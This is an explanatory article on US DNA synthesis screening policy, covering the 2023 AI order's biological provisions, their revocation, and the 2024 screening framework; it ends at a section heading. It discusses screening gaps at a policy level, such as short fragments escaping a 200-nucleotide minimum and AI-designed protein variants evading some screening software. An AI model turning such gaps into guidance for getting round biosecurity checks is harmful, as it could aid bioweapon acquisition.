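# US gene synthesis screening and the 2023 AI order's biological safeguards under the second Trump administration

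## How DNA orders are screened and why AI policy took up the practice

Gene synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA and RNA before filling them. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and finds out who the buyer is and, where necessary, what the material is for. American companies began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. Since 2023, screening has also been part of US policy on artificial intelligence, because officials fear that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create.

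Two measures from Joe Biden's presidency connected AI policy with DNA screening. An executive order on AI (the 2023 AI order) called for stronger biological safeguards. Under a set of screening rules from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP (the 2024 framework), federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework by August. A year after that deadline, no revision had appeared. On 17 August 2026, The Washington Post reported that the White House was working to strengthen safeguards against biological attack, with AI as a main reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the article as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

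Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, against three between 2006 and 2018. Only a few events decided the fate of the two Biden measures or bear directly on what followed:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the 2023 AI order (Executive Order 14110).
- 29 April 2024: OSTP issues the 2024 framework.
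- January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 AI order.
- 5 May 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14292 on biological research (the 2025 research order), which reopens the 2024 framework.
- August 2025: the deadline for a new framework passes.
- 29 January 2026: Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduce a bill to require screening across the private market.
- 17 August 2026: The Washington Post reports the rebuilding of White House biosecurity work.
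- 5 November 2026: the White House issues the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2026 screening policy).

### What suppliers make and who buys it

DNA and RNA are chains of units called nucleotides, whose order carries genetic information. A synthetic nucleic acid is a chain built to a specified sequence, either chemically or with enzymes. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), distinguishes synthetic chains from natural ones, which researchers isolate from an organism. The distinction matters for security because a laboratory that orders synthetic DNA needs only the sequence, which is text, and not a sample of the source organism.

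The customer sends that text to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. Suppliers include IDT and Twist Bioscience in the United States and BGI in China. Pharmaceutical companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms make most purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and American buyers account for about 30 to 40% of the world total. Customers use the material to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, among other things. A growing number of orders are for oligonucleotides, pieces shorter than a gene.

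A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA. ASPR's definition includes floor-standing machines if the maker sells them for use within a laboratory or institution. A company that fills DNA orders receives each sequence before making it, but no outside company needs to see what a laboratory makes on its own machine, so any check has to happen when the machine is sold or inside the machine itself. Since 2023, HHS has encouraged manufacturers to do both by confirming that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, keeping track of the users if the machine changes hands, and building in software that screens each job and logs what the machine produces.

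### The course of an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a regulated bacterium to develop a diagnostic test. The supplier's software first compares the order with a reference collection of sequences, a step called sequence screening. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body, use a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens and at least one large public databank, such as the National Institutes of Health's GenBank. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would encode and compares that with protein databases. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes these steps as part of the consortium's protocol.

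Dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes, so the software needs a rule for what counts as a match. In 2010 HHS recommended the "best match" rule, under which the software flags a stretch of DNA if the most similar sequence in the databank belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. Screening rules use the term "sequence of concern" for DNA they link to such an agent.

The laboratory's gene produces a match, so the order goes to a human expert. A match shows only that the order deserves a closer look. Under the IGSC protocol, the expert can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it.

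Customer screening has usually begun by then. Every customer of an IGSC member supplies an institution, a shipping address, a phone number and an email address, and the company looks the name up in national databases. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also asks about the intended use and seeks evidence that the buyer is a legitimate researcher. ASPR's examples of evidence are an institutional affiliation, the name of a biosafety officer, a record that the institution reviewed and approved the research, a publication history and grant numbers, most of which a university laboratory should already have.

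The supplier fills the order if the answers satisfy it and can otherwise refuse. HHS advises suppliers with concerns they cannot settle to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Epstein and colleagues consider reporting difficult for a business because it depends on its customers' trust and has to protect their intellectual property. Suppliers also keep records. In 2010, HHS recommended keeping them for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecutions under a federal law on biological agents. In 2023, it recommended three years, or eight where possible.

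### From a polio experiment to federal guidance

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, Cello, Paul and Wimmer, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The result did not surprise virologists, because David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had shown two decades earlier that a DNA copy of the polio genome could produce the virus. But the Stony Brook team had worked from published sequence data and commercially available DNA, without starting from any live virus, which changed the policy debate. Wimmer told The New York Times that the study was a warning.

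Companies acted before the government did. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the DNA supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that federal rules restrict most tightly. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a short fragment of smallpox virus DNA and wrote that many suppliers checked their orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium, partly to press for well-defined regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

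The firms then disagreed over how much human review to pay for. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list, with no human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and they withdrew the proposal within months. That November both joined three other companies in founding the IGSC, whose protocol kept human review.

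In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government require common screening standards and tie research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. An interagency working group preferred voluntary guidance, which agencies can revise as the science changes and which needs no new regulatory system. HHS published a draft, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in 2009, issued the final version in October 2010, and replaced it with much broader guidance in October 2023.

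| | HHS guidance of 2010 | HHS guidance of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA, examined in stretches of 200 nucleotides | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded, from 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Those of agents under select agent rules or export controls | The same, plus others that contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Who should act | Suppliers | Suppliers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, research institutions and users |
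| Customer checks | Confirm identity and look for warning signs | Also confirm a legitimate use when the order contains a sequence of concern |

Several people who commented on the draft found the wider definition of a sequence of concern ambiguous, and HHS acknowledged that a complete database of such sequences might not yet exist. The 2023 text left more to suppliers' judgment than the 2010 text, which had let them rely on two lists already in law.

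Both versions were voluntary, but the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found in 2015 that most suppliers complied with the first. It also noted that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers, so a rule about which suppliers they could use would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply. The 2023 AI order took up that idea.

### Why AI policy took an interest in DNA orders

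HHS published its synthesis screening guidance on 13 October 2023, and the AI order Biden signed on 30 October directed agencies to help put it into practice, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

An AI model produces information, such as an explanation of a laboratory method or the design of a protein, but someone who wants to turn a new sequence into an organism still has to obtain the physical genetic material. Mehta and Hopkins call synthesis the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical, and report that researchers still consider it the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, takes the same view. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines will screen both orders and customers, while access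 stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers.

Screening a DNA order also works no matter which chatbot, design program or textbook the customer used. Leading American AI companies block their models from answering risky biological questions and reserve more capable systems for trusted partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that these guardrails are imperfect. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can obtain free, lacked the same protections. In June 2026 technologists joined life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials in calling for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* published by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

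The value of screening depends on what other obstacles an attacker faces. Some researchers argue that obtaining DNA is only the start of a complicated process, and that the rest requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening requirements are largely performative because research institutions already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Others value screening mainly as due diligence that protects the industry from liability. Those most worried about the risk expect AI to enable more people to engineer pandemic agents, and they want screening to be universal.

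AI could weaken the sceptics' argument. If a model can coach a beginner through laboratory work, the need for tacit knowledge offers less protection, and controls on materials matter more. Epstein and colleagues think that language models could substantially lower the expertise barrier, so they advise caution in selling synthetic DNA. The experts in the Washington Post article still saw the gap between the digital and the biological world as a major hurdle, though it may narrow as companies automate laboratories.

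### Guidance, orders, funding conditions and statutes

Suppliers can legally ignore voluntary screening guidance, such as the HHS texts of 2010 and 2023. HHS chose voluntary guidance partly because, according to ASPR's FAQ, the government lacks authority to regulate the sale, use or transfer of most synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines. The exceptions fall mostly under the select agent rules and export controls, which cover some sequences from listed pathogens and toxins.

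An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can set deadlines and tell agencies to write policies, but it does not by itself require private companies to screen DNA, and a later president can revoke it. Revoking an order does not automatically revoke the policies agencies have already issued under it. For example, Mehta and Hopkins write that the revocation of the 2023 AI order put the 2024 framework's standing in doubt, but Trump needed a further order, in May 2025, to have the framework rewritten.

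Under the 2024 framework, researchers who took federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers and manufacturers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This funding condition placed the duty on researchers, but suppliers that did not follow the framework risked losing customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. The condition did not cover work without federal money, including an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The 2026 screening policy is also a funding condition, and a future administration can revise it, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What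 about everyone else?* points out.

Congress has passed no law requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Such a statute could bind every supplier and customer regardless of who pays, and could carry criminal penalties, and a president could not revoke it. In December 2004, Congress did make the unauthorised acquisition, engineering or synthesis of smallpox virus a crime, with a prison term of 25 years to life. The law defines the virus by similarity, at more than 85% of the smallpox sequence. That arguably includes vaccinia, the harmless relative used as the smallpox vaccine, and DNA manufacturers worried that an innocent order might make them party to a serious felony. The biosecurity advisory board recommended repeal in 2006. Only Congress can correct a flawed definition in a statute, whereas an agency can correct one in its own guidance.

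## What the 2023 AI order required on biology and what its revocation ended

The 2023 AI order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects from fraud and privacy to visas for skilled workers. Its biological provisions were in section 4, on safety and security. Companies developing the largest AI models had to report on their work to the government. Federal agencies had to study whether AI could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OSTP had to write rules for screening synthetic DNA, and other agencies would make following them a condition of their research funding.

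None of these provisions prohibited a company from training or releasing an AI model. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the companies' duty to report ended at once. The revocation could not undo finished studies, and it did not automatically cancel the 2024 framework or the national security memorandum on AI, both of which the order had called for.

### Reports from the largest AI developers

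Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its first example of such a task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain a weapon of the four kinds above. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against that use.

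Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and how they protected both from theft. They also had to disclose the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. NIST was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had chosen to run on whether their models made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

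The legal power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

Commerce was to decide how large a model had to be before its developer had to report. Until it did, the order set the general threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the arithmetic steps performed during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

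The order gives no reason for the difference. The advocacy group Encode offered a likely one in its comment on Commerce's later proposal, arguing that a model trained narrowly on biological data could be at least as dangerous as a general model while using far less computing power. A general model spends much of its training on subjects unrelated to pathogens, while a specialised model spends nearly all of it on biology, so computing power is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A single threshold set high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would probably exclude the specialised models too. However, the lower threshold fit awkwardly with the order's own definition, since a model trained on genetic sequences may have neither broad training data nor tens of billions of parameters.

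On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations within six months would notify the bureau by email each quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters.

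The proposal did not cover the lower biological threshold, which BIS left to "a separate survey". Under the proposed rule, developers of large general models would still have reported their tests for biological weapons risk, but developers of smaller, specialised biological models would have had no regular duty to report.

### Studies and tests by federal agencies

Six other tasks in the order bore on biological weapons. The dates below follow from the number of days the order allowed.

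| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and report to the president | 27 April 2024 |
| Department of Energy | Plan tools for testing whether models can generate outputs that pose biological and other threats | 26 July 2024 |
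| NIST | Write guidelines for red-team tests and begin work on benchmarks, including for biosecurity | 26 July 2024 |
| Commerce Department | Consult the public and report on powerful models whose weights are widely available | 26 July 2024 |
| Chief Data Officer Council | Write guidelines for checking whether releasing federal data could aid weapons development | 26 July 2024 |

Homeland Security's task came closest to preparing regulation. The department had to report on which types of model might pose a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use, including through safety evaluations. Any requirement would have needed a further decision.

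The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were to conduct a broader study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The study was also to consider what might happen if developers trained models on pathogen data that the government owns or pays for.

The Energy Department had to develop guardrails as well as tests, but the order did not require companies to adopt them. The data guidelines could have had a more direct effect. Agencies had 180 days after receiving them to review their data and address the most serious risks, including the risk that someone would use the data to train an AI system. If the council issued the guidelines on time, the agencies' deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation.

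Citing an archived White House press release, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that much of the order's work on reports, recommendations and research opportunities was complete by then. The trade publication SC Media mentions documents on the risks of AI misuse and an open-source platform for testing machine learning models.

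### The instruction to write DNA screening rules

In the order, Biden said that AI could substantially increase the risk of synthetic DNA being misused. He gave OSTP 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to establish a framework encouraging suppliers to screen their orders. OSTP had to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, choose methods for screening orders and customers, and describe how suppliers should report suspicious activity. It issued the framework on 29 April.

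The order required every agency that funds life sciences research to make its funding conditional on recipients using suppliers that followed the framework. Agencies had 180 days from the framework's publication, until 26 October 2024, to do this. The order placed no direct requirement on suppliers, which could show that they qualified by attesting that they followed the framework.

Two agencies had supporting tasks. NIST had to start working with industry on technical specifications for screening, secure management of databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that a supplier's system met the specifications. Homeland Security had to devise stress tests for suppliers' screening systems by the same October date, then report the results to the White House every year.

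### Were these "AI restrictions"?

The order required a company to tell the government if tests showed that its model could help with a biological weapon, but it set no safety standard that the model had to pass and did not direct Commerce to stop the release. Calling the biological provisions "AI restrictions" is therefore misleading, although The Washington Times (2025) reported the revocation as the removal of "government-imposed constraints" on AI.

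The reporting duty was still a legal obligation. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for ignoring the proposed rule, and that BIS could have asked about subjects beyond those listed in it. In practice, Bullock expected the rule to require little more of AI companies than occasional emails. He supported it as a first step towards regulating the most advanced models, and an opponent of regulation could reasonably have objected to it for the same reason.

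The DNA provision led to a restriction on purchases that would apply to federally funded biologists whether or not they used AI, but not to AI companies that took no federal research money. The review of government data might also have kept some datasets from the public, including AI developers. The other biological provisions produced information, advice or testing tools.

### The revocation and the reviews that followed

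Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as one of 78 Biden actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section of that document criticises diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2025) reported that Trump left in place a separate order on the energy needs of AI data centres, which Biden had signed the week before.

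The revoking order also required two reviews. The heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda Trump should rescind.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, which set up a review devoted to AI. The president's advisers on science, AI and national security had to identify actions taken under the 2023 order that might obstruct a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime.

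The January order did not name the DNA framework or any other biological measure. It listed national security among the purposes of AI dominance, so an official could have defended a biological safeguard as consistent with the new policy. The review cast doubt on the earlier work without deciding whether any particular part would remain.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

The administration argued that the 2023 order was bad for innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) describes the order's requirements for companies as unnecessarily burdensome and a threat to American technological leadership. The 2024 Republican platform had promised repeal on similar grounds, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence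 Agency, made a similar argument in a post quoted by The Washington Times, saying that most of AI's problems call for faster innovation.

The White House statement does not discuss biological weapons. Commerce's own estimate suggests that reporting would not have been a heavy burden. BIS expected its proposed survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, which it described as well-resourced technology firms. This estimate leaves out any cost from later regulation, which may have worried opponents more.

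Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted to file twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how the government could use the information. Neither company objected to BIS making reporting compulsory.

Some opponents also objected on legal grounds. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, warning that peacetime use of the same information-gathering power could intrude on business owners and workers.

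Bullock considers this a respectable policy argument but a weak legal one. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Act does not limit surveys to a single occasion. Presidents of both parties have used the Act well outside arms production, for example to supply natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Past surveys under this power were mostly one-off studies of an industry, however, while BIS proposed to collect information indefinitely.

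Critics of the revocation worried about what would replace the order. Gabrielle Hempel, an engineer at the security company Exabeam, told SC Media that AI needs clear guardrails, citing the dangers of deepfakes and bias. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) emphasised the loss of infrastructure for testing the most advanced models. On biology, officials could no longer rely on the order to obtain a company's results on biological weapons risk, and had to depend on what companies chose to share. Companies had already promised to share some safety information, but those promises were vague and unenforceable.

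### What ended and what remained

The duties to report on models and to disclose tests for biological weapons risk ended on 20 January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described the halt as immediate. Commerce's proposed rule also stopped before it was finalized, according to IAPP. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of it unless the next administration changed course. The Defense Production Act did not change, but Commerce lost the president's instruction to use it for this purpose. Other continuing tasks, such as Homeland Security's annual report on DNA screening, also lost their basis in the order.

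The revocation did not erase completed work, including the answers Commerce had already received to its January 2024 survey and the reports and technical guidance that agencies had finished. IAPP quoted Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, as expecting such work to stay in place unless agencies moved to replace it. Officials could still use a finished report, but the order no longer required anyone to act on its recommendations.

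The revocation did not itself end the 2024 framework, because OSTP had issued it as a separate document. But the framework was still vulnerable, because the instruction to make it a funding condition came from the revoked order, and both January reviews covered the framework as an action taken under that order. HHS's voluntary screening guidance was more secure because it predated the AI order.

### The October 2024 memorandum

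The AI order had also required a national security memorandum on AI by 26 July 2024. Biden issued it on 24 October as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence, but it also set tasks for testing AI models for biological risks.

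The memorandum states that it fulfils an instruction in the 2023 order, but it was a separate presidential directive, and Trump did not include it in his list of revocations. It went to the national security adviser for review. Before the inauguration, the Institute for Law & AI noted that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but that national security policy often carries over between administrations.

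NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's second term, until he replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSM-25's biological testing tasks then lost their force, and any that continued needed another basis. The administration said in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026) that the replacement gave only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Neither the administration's stated reasons nor EPIC's objection concerned biological testing.

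Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the new memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution. But that order did not bring back compulsory reporting, since it does not require AI companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

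## How the 2024 screening framework worked

The 2023 AI order instructed OSTP to write the 2024 framework. OSTP (2024) listed six actions for DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. The framework did not legally require companies to take these actions, but researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from companies that declared they took them.

OSTP revised the text in September 2024, which gave researchers more time, exempted some harmless sequences and tightened the rules for suppliers' declarations.

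### The funding condition

Agencies were to write the condition into their award terms, using their existing legal powers. It covered all types of DNA and RNA, up to whole genomes, and could apply to awards made abroad. An agency head could grant exceptions for health or national security priorities, case by case, after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter to grants officers dated 22 November 2024, supplied the wording for the department's awards. Recipients had to obtain synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from companies "that attest to implementing" the framework. They also had to copy the term into any subaward, such as one from a lead university to a partner, that might involve these purchases.

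The original text kept the AI order's October 2024 deadline for agencies. The September revision added a grace period until April 2025, according to the editor's note on the White House announcement, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Epstein and colleagues give the exact start date as 26 April 2025, nine days before the 2025 research order reopened the framework. The Energy Department moved sooner, instructing officers by letter to apply the condition within 30 days. Its award term covered awards issued after October 2024.

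The framework defined suppliers broadly. Besides ordinary DNA companies, it covered contract research organisations, automated biofoundries and cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely through software. A university facility that made DNA for the university's own researchers also counted, but a scientist who made DNA for a collaborator did not. Suppliers that sold through resellers had to ensure the resellers followed the framework too.

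### The six duties of a supplier

A supplier's first duty was to declare that it followed the framework, either on a public website or directly to both the customer and the funding agency. The revised wording, reproduced in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), required a signature from someone authorized to answer for the company. The company had to renew the declaration by 1 January each year. If it stopped following the framework, it had 72 hours to tell the federally funded customers and agencies that had received its declaration.

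The second duty was sequence screening. Suppliers had to check every 200-nucleotide stretch of an order and the protein that stretch would encode. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, the unit of a protein, so 200 nucleotides correspond to about 66 amino acids. A cell can start reading a strand at any of three positions, and double-stranded DNA has two strands, so the software had to test six possible translations. Suppliers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software.

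Suppliers had to establish the customer's identity for every order, as OSTP clarified in September. If an order contained a sequence of concern, the supplier also had to confirm that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the material. The order form had to let customers declare a sequence of concern, and the supplier had to ask whether they would pass the material on. The warning signs listed in the Johns Hopkins center's FAQ include a request to mislabel the package, an offer to pay in cash and delivery to a home address.

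Each supplier set its own criteria for refusing orders and was to report any order it refused to the relevant authorities, including the FBI where appropriate. OSTP also encouraged suppliers to tell the Commerce Department about suspected breaches of export controls.

Suppliers had to keep screening records for at least three years. These included their checks on approved customers and their reasons for each decision about a flagged customer, so that an investigator could later learn why a company had shipped a dangerous sequence.

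The last duty was information security. Suppliers had to protect their customers' identities and designs, which are often commercial secrets. They also had to secure any database of dangerous sequences found in unregulated organisms, because a list of genes known to make microbes more harmful could help an attacker.

### What counted as a sequence of concern

In the first stage, the framework kept HHS's "best match" rule and applied it to the select agent list and, for international orders, the Commerce Department's export control list. It did not treat a sequence as one of concern if an unregulated organism had an identical one.

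This rule was simple, but it was an imprecise way to identify dangerous sequences. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) points out that many sequences unique to regulated organisms are harmless, while some dangerous ones come from other organisms. A regulated bacterium has many genes for routine tasks such as copying its DNA, and under the April text an order for one of these could trigger the same customer checks as an order for a toxin gene.

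The September revision let suppliers skip the legitimacy check for genes whose function could not reasonably contribute to disease or toxicity. One example was the gene for DNA gyrase, an enzyme bacteria use to manage the coiling of their DNA. The exemption did not cover any sequence from a regulated virus, or sequences that could restore the virulence of a weakened strain.

Epstein and colleagues say the revision limited the framework to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, which they consider a significant break with earlier US policy. The wording reproduced by Johns Hopkins, however, allowed suppliers to exempt a gene but did not require them to. A bacterial gene of unknown function would probably have remained covered, because nobody could show that it was harmless.

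The best match rule was also limited because it depends on sequence similarity, and two proteins can do the same job with quite different sequences. AI made this limitation more serious. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, Twist Bioscience, IDT and other organisations showed that AI protein design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. According to Epstein and colleagues, the team also helped develop a patch, after which the software missed only 3% of the malicious orders. OSTP's framework had already listed better detection of sequences with equivalent functions among the advances that would inform later updates.

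### The changes planned for October 2026

The framework set a second stage for 13 October 2026, three years after HHS issued the guidance on which OSTP had built.

| | First stage | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch screened | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated organisms and toxins | Also other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
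| Orders split into pieces | No specific duty | Detect short pieces that one customer could assemble into a sequence of concern |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Vet buyers and track use of the machine | Also screen each sequence before making it |

Under the first-stage minimum, suppliers did not have to screen pieces shorter than 200 nucleotides, although a skilled laboratory can join short pieces into a longer sequence. Reducing the minimum to 50 would have made it harder to evade screening this way, but it would also have caused more false alarms, because short stretches are more likely to match something by chance. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes this trade-off as unresolved. Suppliers would also have had to consider a customer's orders together, whether they arrived in one batch or over months.

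The wider definition bound suppliers less firmly than the 50-nucleotide figure. They had only to "make efforts" to screen for dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, and OSTP supplied no list of them. It gave suppliers three factors to consider: the scientific evidence that a sequence causes harm, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it. Two companies could apply these factors in good faith and reach different answers. A group of federal agencies was to review the science before the October date and recommend changes if necessary.

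### Benchtop synthesizers

In the first stage, manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers had to vet both the customer and the customer's institution, and verify that the institution would help restrict the machine to legitimate users. They also had to track the machine if it changed hands.

The framework also covered some machines that laboratories already owned. Some synthesizers run only on chemicals sold by their manufacturer. The manufacturer was to check that customers were legitimate before selling them these chemicals, even if it had not vetted them when they bought the machine. A laboratory that failed the check could keep its synthesizer but might soon run out of chemicals.

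The framework did not require manufacturers to build sequence screening into their machines until October 2026, so before then an approved user could make a dangerous sequence without any automatic check. After that date, machines were to check each sequence against a regularly updated database before making it, to a standard similar to that for DNA suppliers.

### NIST and industry standards

OSTP left much of the technical detail to NIST. Under the framework, suppliers were to use NIST standards, where these existed, to judge whether their screening was good enough. NIST funded EBRC to gather suppliers, software developers and researchers for six online workshops and a two-day meeting in 2024. EBRC's report includes a draft NIST guide to the evidence a company might collect before signing a declaration. NIST had also developed test sequences that would let an independent third party confirm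 that a supplier's screening was sufficient.

Epstein and colleagues write that when Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, NIST had not produced its specifications or its methods for assessing compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced its stress tests.

Industry standards were stricter than the framework in some respects. In September 2024 the industry consortium IGSC updated its protocol to align with federal policy, but the protocol required members to keep screening records for eight years rather than the framework's three. It also barred members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that did not identify the end users. An international standard published that year, ISO 20688-2, already called for screening sequences as short as 50 base pairs and defined dangerous sequences by their function. But it applied only to double-stranded DNA, while the framework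 also covered single-stranded DNA and RNA.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium's 36 members account for about 80% of the world market. Much of the industry had therefore already promised to do most of what OSTP wanted. The framework probably mattered more for companies outside the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

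### Declarations without checks or penalties

The framework did not require anyone outside a company to verify the company's declaration. In a draft form, CDC, the federal disease control agency, asked the signatory to attest to compliance "to the best of my knowledge" and estimated that the form would take 20 minutes to complete. OSTP said only that it would continue to explore ways to verify compliance, including independent audits.

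An honest company could also be wrong about how well its screening worked. EBRC found that suppliers had no way to measure this. According to Epstein and colleagues, Kane and Parker found in interviews with 18 screening companies that the sensitivity of their methods varied, and attributed this to a lack of standardised oversight. EBRC recommended that a third party trusted by both government and industry assess whether suppliers met the requirements.

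The 2023 AI order required researchers to use suppliers that "adhere" to the framework, but the Energy Department's award term required suppliers that "attest" to implementing it. A laboratory that relied on a supplier's false declaration would still have met that term. Laboratories also had to find these declarations, and Johns Hopkins provided a public list of suppliers that had made one.

Neither the framework nor the Energy Department's award term named a penalty for a supplier that made a false declaration or a researcher who bought from an ineligible company. Agencies can generally withhold money from a grantee that breaks the terms of an award, so researchers faced some risk. A careless supplier faced less, since it would lose federally funded business only if someone discovered the failure. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist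 about later proposals for a national standard, argues that a rule without audits or consequences amounts to voluntary guidance.

### Orders split between suppliers

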